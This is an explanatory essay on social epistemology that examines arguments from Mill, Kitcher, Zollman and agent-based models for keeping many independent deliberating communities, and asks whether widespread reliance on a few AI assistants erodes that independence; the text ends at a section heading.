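# Social-epistemology arguments for keeping many independent deliberating communities

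## The claim that separate communities find better answers

Social epistemology is the study of how groups of people come to know things and how a society might organize its inquiries to learn more. One idea in the field, much older than the field's name, is that a society with many communities that think and experiment independently will find better answers and correct its mistakes more reliably than a society that reasons as a single group. A deliberating community is a group whose members reason together about what is true or how to live, and then act on the result. Examples include monasteries, research fields, and towns with working councils. Four arguments provide most of the support for this idea: John Stuart Mill's case for experiments in living, Philip Kitcher's model of how scientists divide their effort, the Hong–Page theorem on diverse problem solvers, and the Zollman effect,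 in which groups whose members see fewer of one another's results reach the truth more often.

The spread of AI has given this idea practical importance. If communities everywhere put their questions to the same few AI systems, they may lose the separateness that made them useful. According to the argument, society should therefore protect them from that dependence. The claim examined here includes both the general thesis about groups and the recommendation about AI. There is already reason to be wary of the general thesis. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman's survey of research on how the pattern of contacts in a group affects its members' beliefs, concludes that even whether more connections help or harm reliable belief depends on the problem and the group.

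The claim is also narrower than a general defence of diversity. Samuli Reijula, on the research blog reijulab (2026), lists eight things that diversity can do for science. Two of them, fairness to people whom science has shut out and a larger pool of talent, do not bear on whether separate communities get better answers. Reijula also distinguishes differences in how people think from differences in who they are and what they value. The arguments here mostly concern differences in how people think and what they try. A society could have excellent reasons to keep its communities distinct even if all these arguments failed.

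### Three meanings of "independent"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "independent", which covers at least three conditions. Suppose three gardening clubs in neighbouring valleys lose their tomatoes to blight every August, and each club spends its winter meetings deciding what to try next year.

Suppose first that the clubs never meet or write to one another. They have *limited contact*, meaning that each sees little of the others' results or opinions. All three may still use the same method, shifting the spraying dates a little each year and keeping any shift that helped. They may also all read the same newspaper column. If the columnist has the spraying dates wrong, all three clubs will lose their tomatoes.

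The clubs can have *variety of methods*, meaning that they search for an answer in different ways, even if they share a newsletter with every result in it and still take advice from the same columnist. For example, one club might breed from the plants that survive, another might rebuild its beds to let the air through, and the last might go on spraying.

The clubs could instead meet every month and all adjust their spraying dates, while each takes advice from a different seed merchant who has no dealings with the other two. These clubs have *separate sources*, meaning that they get their information and advice from different places, but they have neither of the other kinds of independence.

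Each of the three conditions can hold without the others, but they affect one another. Clubs that meet every month soon pass on what their merchants told them, and after a few years their sources are only nominally separate. This loss is especially hard to notice. A gardener who learns that two distant clubs spray on the same date will naturally take this as confirmation, even when all three got the date from one column. Statisticians call mistakes that tend to occur together correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence of truth than it looks.

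Groups of AI programs can have the same problem. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), a proposal for organizing research by AI agents, warns that nominally independent agents may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors. It recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's judgment before the reviewers see one another's. The first measure keeps sources separate and the second limits contact, so either could be used without the other.

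### Bandits, landscapes and getting stuck

The formal arguments for independence rest on a few ideas, most of which concern the choice between *exploration* (trying options of unknown value) and *exploitation* (using the option that looks best now). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) illustrates the choice with a scientist who wants a better treatment for a disease. She can work within the dominant hypothesis about the disease's causes, which will probably yield something, or pursue a new idea that will probably yield nothing but might yield a cure.

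*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) observes that a community, unlike a single person, can leave some investigators to explore new approaches and others to exploit known ones, so nobody has to balance the two alone. But exploring burdens the explorer while benefiting everyone. Zollman notes that people left to themselves may do too little of it.

The simplest formal version is the *bandit problem*, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Suppose machine A pays out on 50 per cent of pulls and machine B on 60 per cent, and a gambler knows neither figure. After five pulls on each, A will be ahead about 26 per cent of the time, and after fifty pulls on each, about 13 per cent. A gambler who then settles on A may never discover the mistake, because pulling A gives no information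 about B. If B paid out on 90 per cent of pulls and A on 10 per cent, a handful of pulls would nearly always show which was better. A bandit problem is hard when the payoffs are close together or vary a great deal from pull to pull.

Suppose ten such gamblers are in one room, where everyone sees every pull and plays whichever machine has the better record so far. B has an unlucky start, so all ten switch to A. If B's record is then well below one half, years of play on A will give nobody a reason to go back. This is *premature convergence*, in which a whole group settles on one option before anyone has tried a better one enough. It can happen without anyone being stupid or stubborn, because the gamblers quickly share a misleading result and then stop collecting the evidence that would correct it.

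With five of the ten gamblers in a second room and the door shut, a run of bad luck on B in the first room no longer stops everyone from playing it. If the second room keeps playing B for long enough, its success rate there will settle near six in ten, and when the door opens all ten gamblers can move to the better machine. This is an example of *transient diversity*, meaning differences in what people try that last long enough to find the best option and then fade. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Zollman's 2010 work the argument that such temporary differences improve a community's results in the long run. The fading matters as much as the difference, because one room could keep playing the worse machine forever if the door never opened. Even temporary separation leaves each room with fewer pulls to learn from and delays agreement, and on an easy problem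 it brings no benefit in return.

Zollman uses a bag of marbles to show how sharing opinions can mislead a group in a way that sharing results does not. People draw three marbles each in private, then announce in turn whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Together with your own draw, that makes either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so "red" is already the sensible answer. The second speaker may have reasoned the same way, and the third would have said "red" whatever the draw. So you say "red" too, nobody learns that you drew two blues, and everyone after you does the same. A group of perfectly rational people can therefore end up wrong even when all their draws together point to the right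 colour. They would have done better to show their marbles, which suggests that what communities share with one another matters as well as how much they share.

Bandit problems have few options. For problems with hundreds or thousands of options, modellers use a *landscape*, in which each place is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in evolutionary biology in 1932, with genotypes as places and fitness as height. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin 2026) applies it to teams developing a drug for a neglected disease. Each team makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to adopt a certain assumption in its method. Ten such decisions give 1,024 possible strategies.

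The decisions usually affect one another, so a team cannot settle each on its merits and combine the winners. Say a team's present strategy scores 60. Adding a new screening tool alone would lower the score to 40, and adding a new animal model alone would lower it to 50, but adding both would raise it to 90. A team that changes one thing at a time, and keeps only changes that help, will stay at 60. It has reached a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves, though a better one exists elsewhere. In the family of landscapes that Fazelpour and colleagues use, a number called K sets how many other decisions each decision depends on. At K = 0 the landscape has a single peak, which a team can reach through small improvements. As K grows, the landscape has more peaks, and small improvements tend to lead teams to the lower ones.

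The two models are difficult for different reasons. Bad luck can mislead the gambler, and more pulls on the neglected machine would correct this. In a standard landscape model, a team learns the height of a place as soon as it stands there, so it learns nothing by repeating the trial. A second team that started somewhere else, or one willing to change two things at once, would help the team stuck at 60. So bandit and landscape results may both support "diversity" but justify different recommendations.

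### What a simulated community is

Much of the evidence for these arguments comes from computer simulations called agent-based models. Each agent follows simple rules and represents a person or an institution, and a simulated community is a set of agents with a list of who can see whose results. In the typical bandit version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each agent is a scientist with a belief about which of two treatments works better. In every round, each scientist tries the treatment she believes in, sees how often it succeeds, and adjusts her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. The run counts as a success if, for example, everyone ends up agreeing on the better treatment. To isolate the effect of contact, the modeller can change only who sees whose results and compare how often each arrangement succeeds. For example,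 ten scientists might be arranged in a ring in one set of runs, each seeing only two neighbours' results, and all see everyone's results in another.

No experiment on people can do this as cleanly. Zollman points out that a laboratory might rearrange the contacts among five or ten volunteers but would struggle to do so for a thousand, and that nobody can ask volunteers to switch off a bias to see what the group would do without it. But the models philosophers build are mostly simple and highly idealized, and many of their predictions about whole groups remain untested.

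Another gap is that most of these models represent one scientific community, with each agent standing for one scientist, while the claim concerns many communities, each with its own internal arguments and habits. A finding that scientists should see less of one another's work applies to towns or churches only if a whole town or church learns from evidence roughly as one simulated scientist does. That may be true, but it is an extra assumption that the simulations don't support.

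### How many people use how few systems

AI systems already have enough users to make the worry practical, and three companies supply most of what people use. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company as of late September, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini app a month later. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added together to give a total. The research firm Sensor Tower, whose estimates appear in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), put OpenAI's ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent of the assistant market in late May, Gemini at 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3 per cent, with the other assistants it named below 5 per cent each. The top three took 89 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps. Use is more concentrated when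 measured by visits. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), six leading chatbots had 76 billion sessions in September, and no rival of ChatGPT reached a tenth of them.

### The two steps of the argument

To get from there to a case for protection takes two steps. One is that independence helps a society to find and correct answers. The other is that shared use of AI removes the kind of independence that helps. Both steps have to be about the same kind, and it is easy to slide from one kind to another without noticing. Someone might support the first step with the Zollman effect, which is a result about limited contact, and then support the second by pointing to two towns that consult the same chatbot. Those towns may still know nothing of each other. What they have lost is separate sources, and a theorem or simulation about contact does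 not by itself put a price on that loss. (If the chatbot passes on to one town what the other has tried, it works as a channel of contact too, but someone would have to show that it does.)

Writers who worry about shared AI differ over what might be lost. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, is concerned with independent sources. It warns that when many people consult the same few models before they form a judgment, a crowd of independent minds is reduced to a few outputs, perhaps three to five, which may themselves be correlated. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) raises a similar concern about a handful of language models acting as a central system for distributing knowledge. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) is more concerned with methods. It describes the danger that AI agents will favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems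 and weighing evidence.

Fazelpour and colleagues also discuss the worry about methods, drawing on what Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth". Researchers believe they are exploring the full range of possibilities when their shared tools are leading them all to the same small part of it. An AI system can have this effect without telling researchers what to conclude, by choosing which papers they read or how to turn their question into something measurable.

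Usage figures alone don't establish the second step either, because a billion people can ask a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets without any community handing over its deliberation. The step requires that communities consult these systems on questions they would otherwise have worked out themselves, and that the answers change what they go on to try. It also matters whether the leading systems make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* makes its own argument conditional on biases being correlated across models, since otherwise switching providers would restore the lost diversity. If ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude make different mistakes, communities that choose different systems keep much of their separation, even in a market with three large suppliers.

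## Mill's argument for experiments in living

The oldest of the four arguments concerns how to live, where trial and error is harder than it is with slot machines or drugs. John Stuart Mill made it in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which asks whether people should be as free to act on their opinions as they are to hold them. He thinks they should, so long as they bear the risk themselves. His argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

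1. People are fallible about how to live, and most of what they take for truth is half-truth.
2. The worth of a way of life shows in practice, when somebody tries it.
3. Custom is evidence of what earlier people learned, but limited evidence. Their experience may have been narrow, they may have misread it, or their conclusions may not suit a person of a different character.
4. Few new ways of living would improve on custom, and nobody can reliably pick out those few beforehand.
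5. The pressure to conform stops people from trying new ways at all.

Mill concludes that society should let people live in unusual ways, at their own risk and as long as they don't harm others, so that in time it may become clear which of these ways deserve to become customs.

Mill never quite states the second half of the fourth premise, but his argument depends on it, because if a wise committee could identify the good experiments in advance, society could permit those and forbid the rest.

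The same chapter contains a different argument that is easy to confuse with this one. Mill thinks that choosing one's own life exercises judgment and self-control, as use exercises a muscle, and that a sensible person's way of living is best partly because it is that person's own. This would be a reason for liberty even if nobody ever learned anything from anyone else's life, so it doesn't support the claim that separate communities find better answers. It even counts somewhat against that claim. Mill remarks that a man can't get boots to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is no easier to fit than a boot. If so, one person's success with an odd way of living is weak evidence that it would suit the neighbours. An experiment can still give others more to choose from, by showing that a certain life is possible and roughly what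 a person gives up to live it.

### Europe and China

Mill extends his argument from individuals to whole societies by comparing Europe with China. China, he writes, had the good luck to receive excellent customs early, from sages, and had an efficient system for impressing them on every mind and giving office to those who absorbed them best. According to Mill, the country then stood still for thousands of years as a result. Europe, he argues, kept improving because its nations, classes and individuals were so unlike one another. They took different paths, and each tried to force the others onto its own. These attempts mostly failed, and in time each accepted what the others had found.

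Mill's account of a stationary China now reads badly as history. China invented printing, gunpowder and paper money during the centuries when Mill says it stood still. When *On Liberty* came out, millions of Chinese were living under the Taiping rebels, who had declared land common property and banned foot-binding, which Mill uses in this chapter as his image of conformity. He also says that custom rules "the whole East", and that China could improve further only through foreigners. He had just retired after thirty-five years at the East India Company, which governed much of India on similar assumptions.

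The comparison would be weak evidence even if Mill's facts were right. It has only two cases, which differ in many ways besides diversity, and Mill already had a view of how each had turned out when he chose them. Historians still argue over whether political division helped Europe. The comparison does still suggest a hypothesis, which is that a society might stagnate without anyone teaching it anything false, because everybody is taught the same good customs so well that nobody tries anything else.

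Mill feared that England was going the same way. He complains that people in different ranks and trades now read and hear the same things and go to the same places, and that schooling, trade and better communications make them still more alike. He treats this as one process, but shared reading deprives people of separate sources, while travel and trade bring them into more contact. Mill was much less hostile to contact than this passage suggests.

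### What counts as a result

Mill says that living a way of life will prove its worth, but he does not say what the proof would look like. Elizabeth Anderson, in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), finds an answer in Mill's biography. His father and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham brought him up on Bentham's theory of the good, in which pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pleasures differ only in amount. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill recalls that reading Bentham at fifteen, in the winter of 1821, gave him the aim in life of reforming the world, and that he identified his own happiness entirely with that aim. In 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about. He realized that he would not, and fell into a long depression.

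If Bentham was right, Mill's upbringing should have made him happy, because it had tied his pleasures to the general good and he was busy pursuing it. Worse for the theory, Mill could not use it to understand his depression or find a remedy. Poetry and new friends helped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came out of the depression more concerned with feeling, culture and creativity, and critical of Bentham's psychology. In Anderson's reading, he needed a theory that ranked some goods, such as beauty and dignity, as higher in kind than others. A conception of the good passes her test if the person living by it finds it compelling and can use it to explain and get through a crisis.

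This is a reasonable account of how people give up a philosophy of life, but Mill's experience is limited as evidence for others. Eric Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal the test is, since Mill is the subject, the observer and the judge, writing decades later. One clear failure counts against a theory that is supposed to hold for everybody. But a defender of Bentham could blame overwork or a harsh father, and depressions often lift whatever the sufferer believes. Choosing a replacement theory is harder still. Samuel Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, uses the failures of development in the same *Autobiography* to support a perfectionist reading of Mill, in which a good life consists in developing human capacities. Clark's reading has a good deal in common with Anderson's, and one life provides little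 evidence for choosing between them.

Ryan Muldoon, in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living* (2015), moves the argument from individuals to politics. Many political philosophers hold that a society's basic rules are legitimate when all reasonable citizens could accept them for reasons they share. Muldoon proposes that people's ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives justifies a political culture. On this view, agreement alone shows little, because it may come from the pressure to fit in that worried Mill. In passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon adds that large experiments can test ideas about what people owe one another as well as ideas about the good life, and that the testing never ends.

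Extending Mill's argument from individuals to deliberating communities removes a safeguard. Mill's experimenter bears the consequences himself, while a town that tries a new scheme of property or punishment imposes them on everyone in it, including children and the people who voted against it. The alternatives also need a fair trial. We can have some confidence in an arrangement that has outlasted its rivals only if somebody would have noticed a rival doing better.

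### Owen's villages

Outsiders can learn from a trial only if they have a comparison that lets them judge what would have happened otherwise. The trial also needs honest reports, including reports of failure, and members who can observe what is going on and leave if they dislike it. In a standard experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes it, the experimenter also assigns people to different conditions at random. Nobody assigns people to communes at random, and the founders are volunteers and often unusual people.

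Robert Owen (1771–1858) shows how much this matters. In 1800 he took over the cotton mills at New Lanark, a Scottish village of about two thousand people, from his father-in-law, David Dale. He improved the housing, opened schools and kept young children out of the mills, because he believed healthy, educated workers would produce more. Schliesser writes that New Lanark was by all accounts immensely profitable. Bentham bought a share in 1813. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16), Owen called New Lanark an experiment to test his principles, not the villagers, and declared the principles valid for all times, persons and circumstances.

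Owen could make a rough comparison between his results and those of Dale, whose earlier reforms he called a partial experiment. But Owen owned the mills and wrote the report, and as Schliesser notes, he did not share his protocols or data. Thousands of visitors could see that the children were clean and well taught, but not whether the profits came from the schools or from a good product in a growing market. Workers who disliked the regime could leave only by giving up both their homes and their jobs.

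In 1825 Owen tried his principles on a community of equals. He bought a town in Indiana, renamed it New Harmony, and invited anyone who liked the idea. At least eight hundred people came in the first year. Early in 1826 they adopted a constitution with common property and equal rights. By mid-1827 the community had broken up, and Owen had lost most of his fortune.

New Harmony was far more open than New Lanark: it had its own newspaper, members argued in public, and people could leave whenever they liked. Even so, people who had been there disagreed about why it failed. Owen blamed the members' characters, which he thought had been formed by a competitive society and needed more training before they could live in common. His son Robert Dale Owen blamed equal pay for unequal work, along with too many idlers and a few crooks among the settlers. Josiah Warren, another member, concluded that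 common property caused the quarrels by forcing people to agree about everything, and he later founded settlements based on individual ownership. All three explanations fit the facts, but the next founder would need to do something different depending on which was right.

Owen had bought the town from the Harmony Society, a German religious sect that had prospered there for ten years, also with common property. So neither the land nor common ownership was enough to make a community fail. But the sect's members also shared a faith, obeyed one leader and had given up sex, and nobody can tell from two cases which of these made the difference. Observers could fairly conclude that Owen's principles did not work for all persons in all circumstances, but they could not tell which principle had failed.

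Counting failed communes would not have helped much either, because a commune could fail for reasons unrelated to co-operation. An Owenite co-operative farm at Ralahine in Ireland, founded in 1831, was doing well until 1833, when its landlord gambled away the estate.

Aylon Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, argues that freedom and learning can conflict in a polycentric system, which has many self-governing units under a common set of rules. Philosophers who value freedom want the units to form and dissolve as people please, but people learn most from planned experiments, with controls that allow conclusions about cause and effect. This is awkward for followers of Mill, who wants ways of life tested whenever "any one thinks fit to try them". Suppose twenty towns want to try a four-day school week. If each starts when it likes, the keen and well-funded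 towns will go first, and it will be hard to tell whether the shorter week caused their good results. If ten towns drawn by lot start this year and the other ten start in three years, everyone will learn more, but half the towns will have given up the freedom to act when they saw fit.

### Local power and central knowledge

The results of these experiments also have to reach other communities. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill writes that it is hardly possible to overrate the value of contact with people unlike oneself. He ranks this benefit of trade above the economic ones and says that every nation needs to borrow from others, in character as well as in practical arts. In *On Liberty*, he similarly writes that we usually first notice our own faults when we meet someone different.

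Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), turns this into a plan for public administration. He writes that "power may be localised, but knowledge, to be most useful, must be centralised". A central office should gather experience from every district, make localities record and publish their proceedings, and tell one place what another has learned. Mill says that leaving the districts entirely to themselves would be like running a school with no schoolmaster, only pupil teachers whom nobody has ever taught. Local people would run poor relief and sanitation because they know the details and have to live with the results. But he sees no reason for police and prisons to vary, because he thinks good management of them is the same everywhere. In extreme cases the centre might dissolve a local council, though it should not appoint a new one.

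Mill wanted people to live differently and to compare their experiences constantly, so it would be a mistake to cite him in favour of limited contact. But he doesn't explain how the differences would survive the comparison. He lists trade and communication among the forces that were making Englishmen alike, and elsewhere praises them as sources of progress. Both can be true, but then a society needs to know how much contact to have and when, and Mill gives no way to work that out.

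### Do federal states learn from one another?

Federations seem like the natural place to try Mill's idea on a large scale. Their constitutions give states or provinces final authority over some subjects, so they can adopt different policies and copy whatever works. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis gave this argument for federalism its best-known form in 1932, when he described the states as laboratories. Michael Da Silva argues in *A Millian Case against Epistemic Arguments for Federalism* (2024) that Mill's own premises count against it.

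One of Da Silva's reasons is the pressure to conform, which Mill thought the main obstacle to experiment. It is often worst in small places, where everyone knows who is unconventional. Mill wrote in an essay of 1862 that "Any despotism is preferable to local despotism". Smaller units also have fewer capable people to choose from when they elect a government. In addition, a central government that delegates power to localities can take it back when a policy goes wrong, or spread a policy that has worked. It can do neither if a province has final authority. Da Silva concludes that local administration under central supervision, which Mill preferred, gets whatever benefit experiments bring with fewer drawbacks. Federalism may still be worth having for other reasons, such as self-government.

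Da Silva also supports his case with work by Tyler and Gerken (2022), reporting that even well-funded US states do little useful experimenting. Legislative sessions are short and cover too many subjects for anyone to master. A new policy is a political risk, voters may not reward its success, the federal government may override it, and a state that waits can copy the result without running its own trial. Da Silva also cites a model by Callander and Harstad (2015) in which states avoid promising experiments because others could learn from them without experimenting themselves.

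Da Silva calls the evidence mixed on whether states learn from the experiments that do take place. For some health policies, states have copied others with similar politics rather than those with the best results, and governments under pressure to act have followed a supposed leader before anyone knew whether its policy worked. In a 2022 study of more than seven hundred US state policies, Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim similarly found that party control has in recent decades become a strong predictor of which states adopt the same policies. The best-known evidence that states do learn is Craig Volden's 2006 study of children's health insurance, which found that states were more likely to copy the programmes of states that had managed to insure more poor children. Learning may have worked in that case because the outcome was easy to measure and most people wanted it, whereas many of the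 questions Mill cared about have no such measure.

This evidence weakens the case for treating states as laboratories more than it weakens the broader case for many communities. Da Silva accepts that local bodies can experiment successfully but objects to giving them final authority. A defender of decentralization can answer him with Mill's first premise, because central governments are fallible too. A centre that orders every district to adopt the best method found so far may cause premature convergence. Da Silva allows that the centre should use this power sparingly so that experiments can continue, and a constitutional guarantee is one way to ensure that restraint.

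Manor offers the defender another reply, which doesn't depend on states copying one another. The institutions people live under partly shape how they think. Citizens of differently governed places may therefore notice different problems and approach them differently, which would give the wider society a variety of methods even if no legislature read another's reports. This works better if places diverge without a plan, whereas a good experiment requires one. But the defender has to show that living under different institutions changes how people solve problems, and that people who think differently will at some point work on the same problem.

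## Kitcher's model of dividing research effort

People who think alike may still try different things if they have a reason to. Philip Kitcher showed how this could work among scientists in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which, according to Samuli Reijula on reijulab, launched the social epistemology of science. The scientists in Kitcher's model know the same facts and reason in the same way. He asks how many of them should work on each of two rival ideas, and whether they would divide themselves that way without being told to.

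Kitcher starts with a fable set in the 1780s, when chemists were giving up phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, in favour of Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen. In the fable, the evidence on the morning of 23 April 1787 gives the phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51, and an experiment by Lavoisier at noon lowers it to 0.49. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all work on phlogiston that morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as the news arrives. No individual has made a mistake, but the community has twice put all its effort into one theory when the two were about equally probable.

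Stubborn people can save a community from this. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists thought they had shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists still kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which was right that the continents move. Kitcher thinks their persistence helped geology, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

Perhaps du Toit was not unreasonable, since a scientist can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher accepts this distinction but doesn't think it removes the problem. Someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to spend her career on a theory she thinks is false. She does have a reason if she cares about what the community will eventually find out, or if she gets something else from the work.

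### Six researchers and two methods

In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, a fixed number of researchers want to solve one problem, such as the structure of an important molecule, and each must choose one of two methods. Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the probability that the method succeeds if n people work on it. This probability is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with each extra person, and levels off at a maximum that represents how promising the method is in itself. To keep the algebra short, he assumes that the two methods never both succeed. He also assumes that everyone can recognize a correct answer.

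Suppose six researchers can each choose between two methods. If n of them use the first, it succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and if n use the second, it succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). One interpretation is that exactly one of the methods is sound, that it is the first with probability 0.7, and that each person using the sound method has an even chance of solving the problem. A lone researcher would have a 0.35 chance with the first method and 0.15 with the second, so anyone who backs the likelier method will choose the first. If all six do this, their chance of solving the problem is about 0.69.

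The sixth person on the first method adds only about one percentage point to that figure, because the other five will almost certainly find the answer without her if the method is sound. If she moves to the second method, the group's chance rises to about 0.83. If another researcher joins her, it rises to about 0.88, the best the group can do. An even split is very slightly worse.

Kitcher writes return functions of this shape as p(1 − e^(−kn)). The best number of people for the first method is then (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the number of researchers, p₁ and p₂ are the two maximum probabilities, and k measures how quickly a method's probability approaches its maximum as people are added. In the example, k is ln 2 and the formula gives 3.6, so the best whole number is four. If fractions of a person are allowed, dividing the group is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A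 large group should therefore divide its effort even between very unequal methods. Even with six researchers, it would be best to assign one to a second method that had a 4 per cent chance of being sound.

Kitcher extends the reasoning to theories, which allows a rough calculation for the chemists of 1787. He counts working on a false theory as a loss equal to the gain from working on a true one. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, having everybody work on the more probable theory is worth only 0.02 of that gain on average. If the chemists split up and give both theories a fair trial, one theory may overcome its difficulties while the other doesn't, which would settle the question. Even if the chance of this is only one in four, and it is worth only half as much as having backed the right theory from the start, splitting up is worth 0.125, about six times as much as staying together. The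 calculation assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its difficulties, which Kitcher admits is very optimistic.

### Credit in place of altruism

Some researchers have to work on the less promising method. They could agree to do so for the common good, but Kitcher regards this as an altruistic ideal that real scientists meet only imperfectly. So he imagines a community of "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for solving the problem. If a method succeeds, each person using it is equally likely to win, so a researcher's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. The calculation is the same if those using the winning method share the credit equally.

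| People on first and second methods | Group's chance of success | Prize chance for each person on the first | Prize chance for each person on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.689 | 0.115 | – |
| 5 and 1 | 0.828 | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.113 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.875 | 0.204 | 0.088 |

With all six on the first method, each has a 0.115 chance of the prize. Anyone who switches to the second method will have it to herself and a 0.150 chance, so somebody switches. Nobody follows her, because a second person to switch would give up a chance of 0.136 for one of 0.113. The stable split is therefore five and one. The wish for credit has raised the group's chance from 0.69 to 0.83 without anyone caring about the group. The chance stays below 0.88 because a second person on the weaker method, though she would help the group, would have to share that method's credit with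 the person already there.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by Michael Strevens, applies this kind of reasoning to a real institution. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close rivals were. Strevens explains the rule as a way of distributing researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He compares it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards each researcher for what she adds to her project's chance of success. Marge would give the six researchers the ideal split of four and two. But where both projects could succeed, Marge also rewards people for making a second success more likely, and society may have no use for the same discovery twice. The priority rule gives no reward for the second success, so more researchers choose the more promising project than under Marge. In *Herding and the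 quest for credit* (2013), Strevens examined how the rule might fail to spread scientists as well as it could.

Kitcher had already found one weakness in relying on ambition. Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people use them. Suppose a hundred researchers face two methods whose maximum chances of success are 0.7 and 0.3, and each method needs twenty people to reach its maximum. Under the formula Kitcher uses for such cases, a researcher who switched alone from the first method to the second would cut her chance of the prize from 0.7 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, so nobody switches. But if the head of a laboratory switches ten people at once, each of them has a 1.5 per cent chance, and others then have a reason to follow until about thirty are using the second method. Kitcher concludes that a certain amount of local autocracy can make science more flexible. This is the nearest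 he comes to an argument for distinct groups, but his laboratories are useful because their members switch together, and they still know what everyone else is doing.

### Followers and mavericks

The researchers in Kitcher's model know from the start which methods exist and how likely each is to work, whereas real researchers learn much of this as they go. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, therefore put simulated scientists on a landscape of 10,201 approaches to a research topic, where height represents the importance of what each approach would reveal. The landscape is mostly flat, with two smooth hills. The scientists start on the flat part and can see only the neighboring approaches and whether anyone has already tried them.

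*Followers* prefer places that others have visited, while *mavericks* avoid them. A third type, the controls, climb when they can and ignore everyone else. In the original results, groups of ten followers never found both summits, and groups of two hundred did so only 12 per cent of the time. Ten mavericks nearly always found both. When Weisberg and Muldoon added ten mavericks to four hundred followers, the group explored 28 per cent of the hills, up from 17 per cent. They believed that the mavericks had helped many followers to get unstuck. They suggested that a good scientific community would have many followers and a few mavericks, because being a maverick is costly.

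Much of the evidence for this attractive picture of science came from programming errors, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. A follower was supposed to move to a visited place only if it was higher than where she stood, but the program also let her move if it was equally high. On flat ground, she would therefore step back and forth between two places forever. Because of a different fault, the controls stood still 98 per cent of the time on flat ground.

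After the repairs, ten followers found both summits in 79 per cent of runs, and ten mavericks did so in 75 per cent. A hundred followers alone explored 23 per cent of the hills, and with fifty mavericks among them they explored 21 per cent. The mavericks contributed only what they found themselves and did not help the followers.

In groups of two hundred, the repaired controls found both summits in 33 steps on average, against 43 for followers and 49 for mavericks. Controls ignore one another, but their speed isn't clear evidence for separation, because each hill has only one summit and a scientist climbing alone can't get stuck below it. Alexander and colleagues also devised a rule under which scientists steer away from anyone working too close and occasionally guess the direction of a summit. Groups using this rule took 32 steps, so attention to others did not have to slow the search.

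On more rugged landscapes, the value of learning from others depended on whether the parts of a solution combined in a pattern. Without a pattern, agents who adopted one another's improvements found no better solutions than agents who worked alone. Adopting improvements could cut a search from about 990 steps to about 215 when there was a pattern. Researchers rarely know which kind of landscape they are on, so Alexander and colleagues doubt that such models can show that a mixture of research styles is good for science in general.

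Later models found that a mixture of research styles can still help. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames implausible modelling choices for the 2009 results, which suggested that all scientists should be mavericks. In her own model, explorers look for approaches unlike anyone else's, while extractors do new work close to what others have found. Groups with both types do best, provided scientists are not too ignorant of work unlike their own or too inflexible to move towards it. So the division of labour in her model depends on a fair amount of contact between scientists. Samuli Pöyhönen, who now publishes as Samuli Reijula, extended the 2009 model in 2017 and found that a mixture of search styles helped only when the problem was hard enough.

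### Copying the best, and copying what looks best

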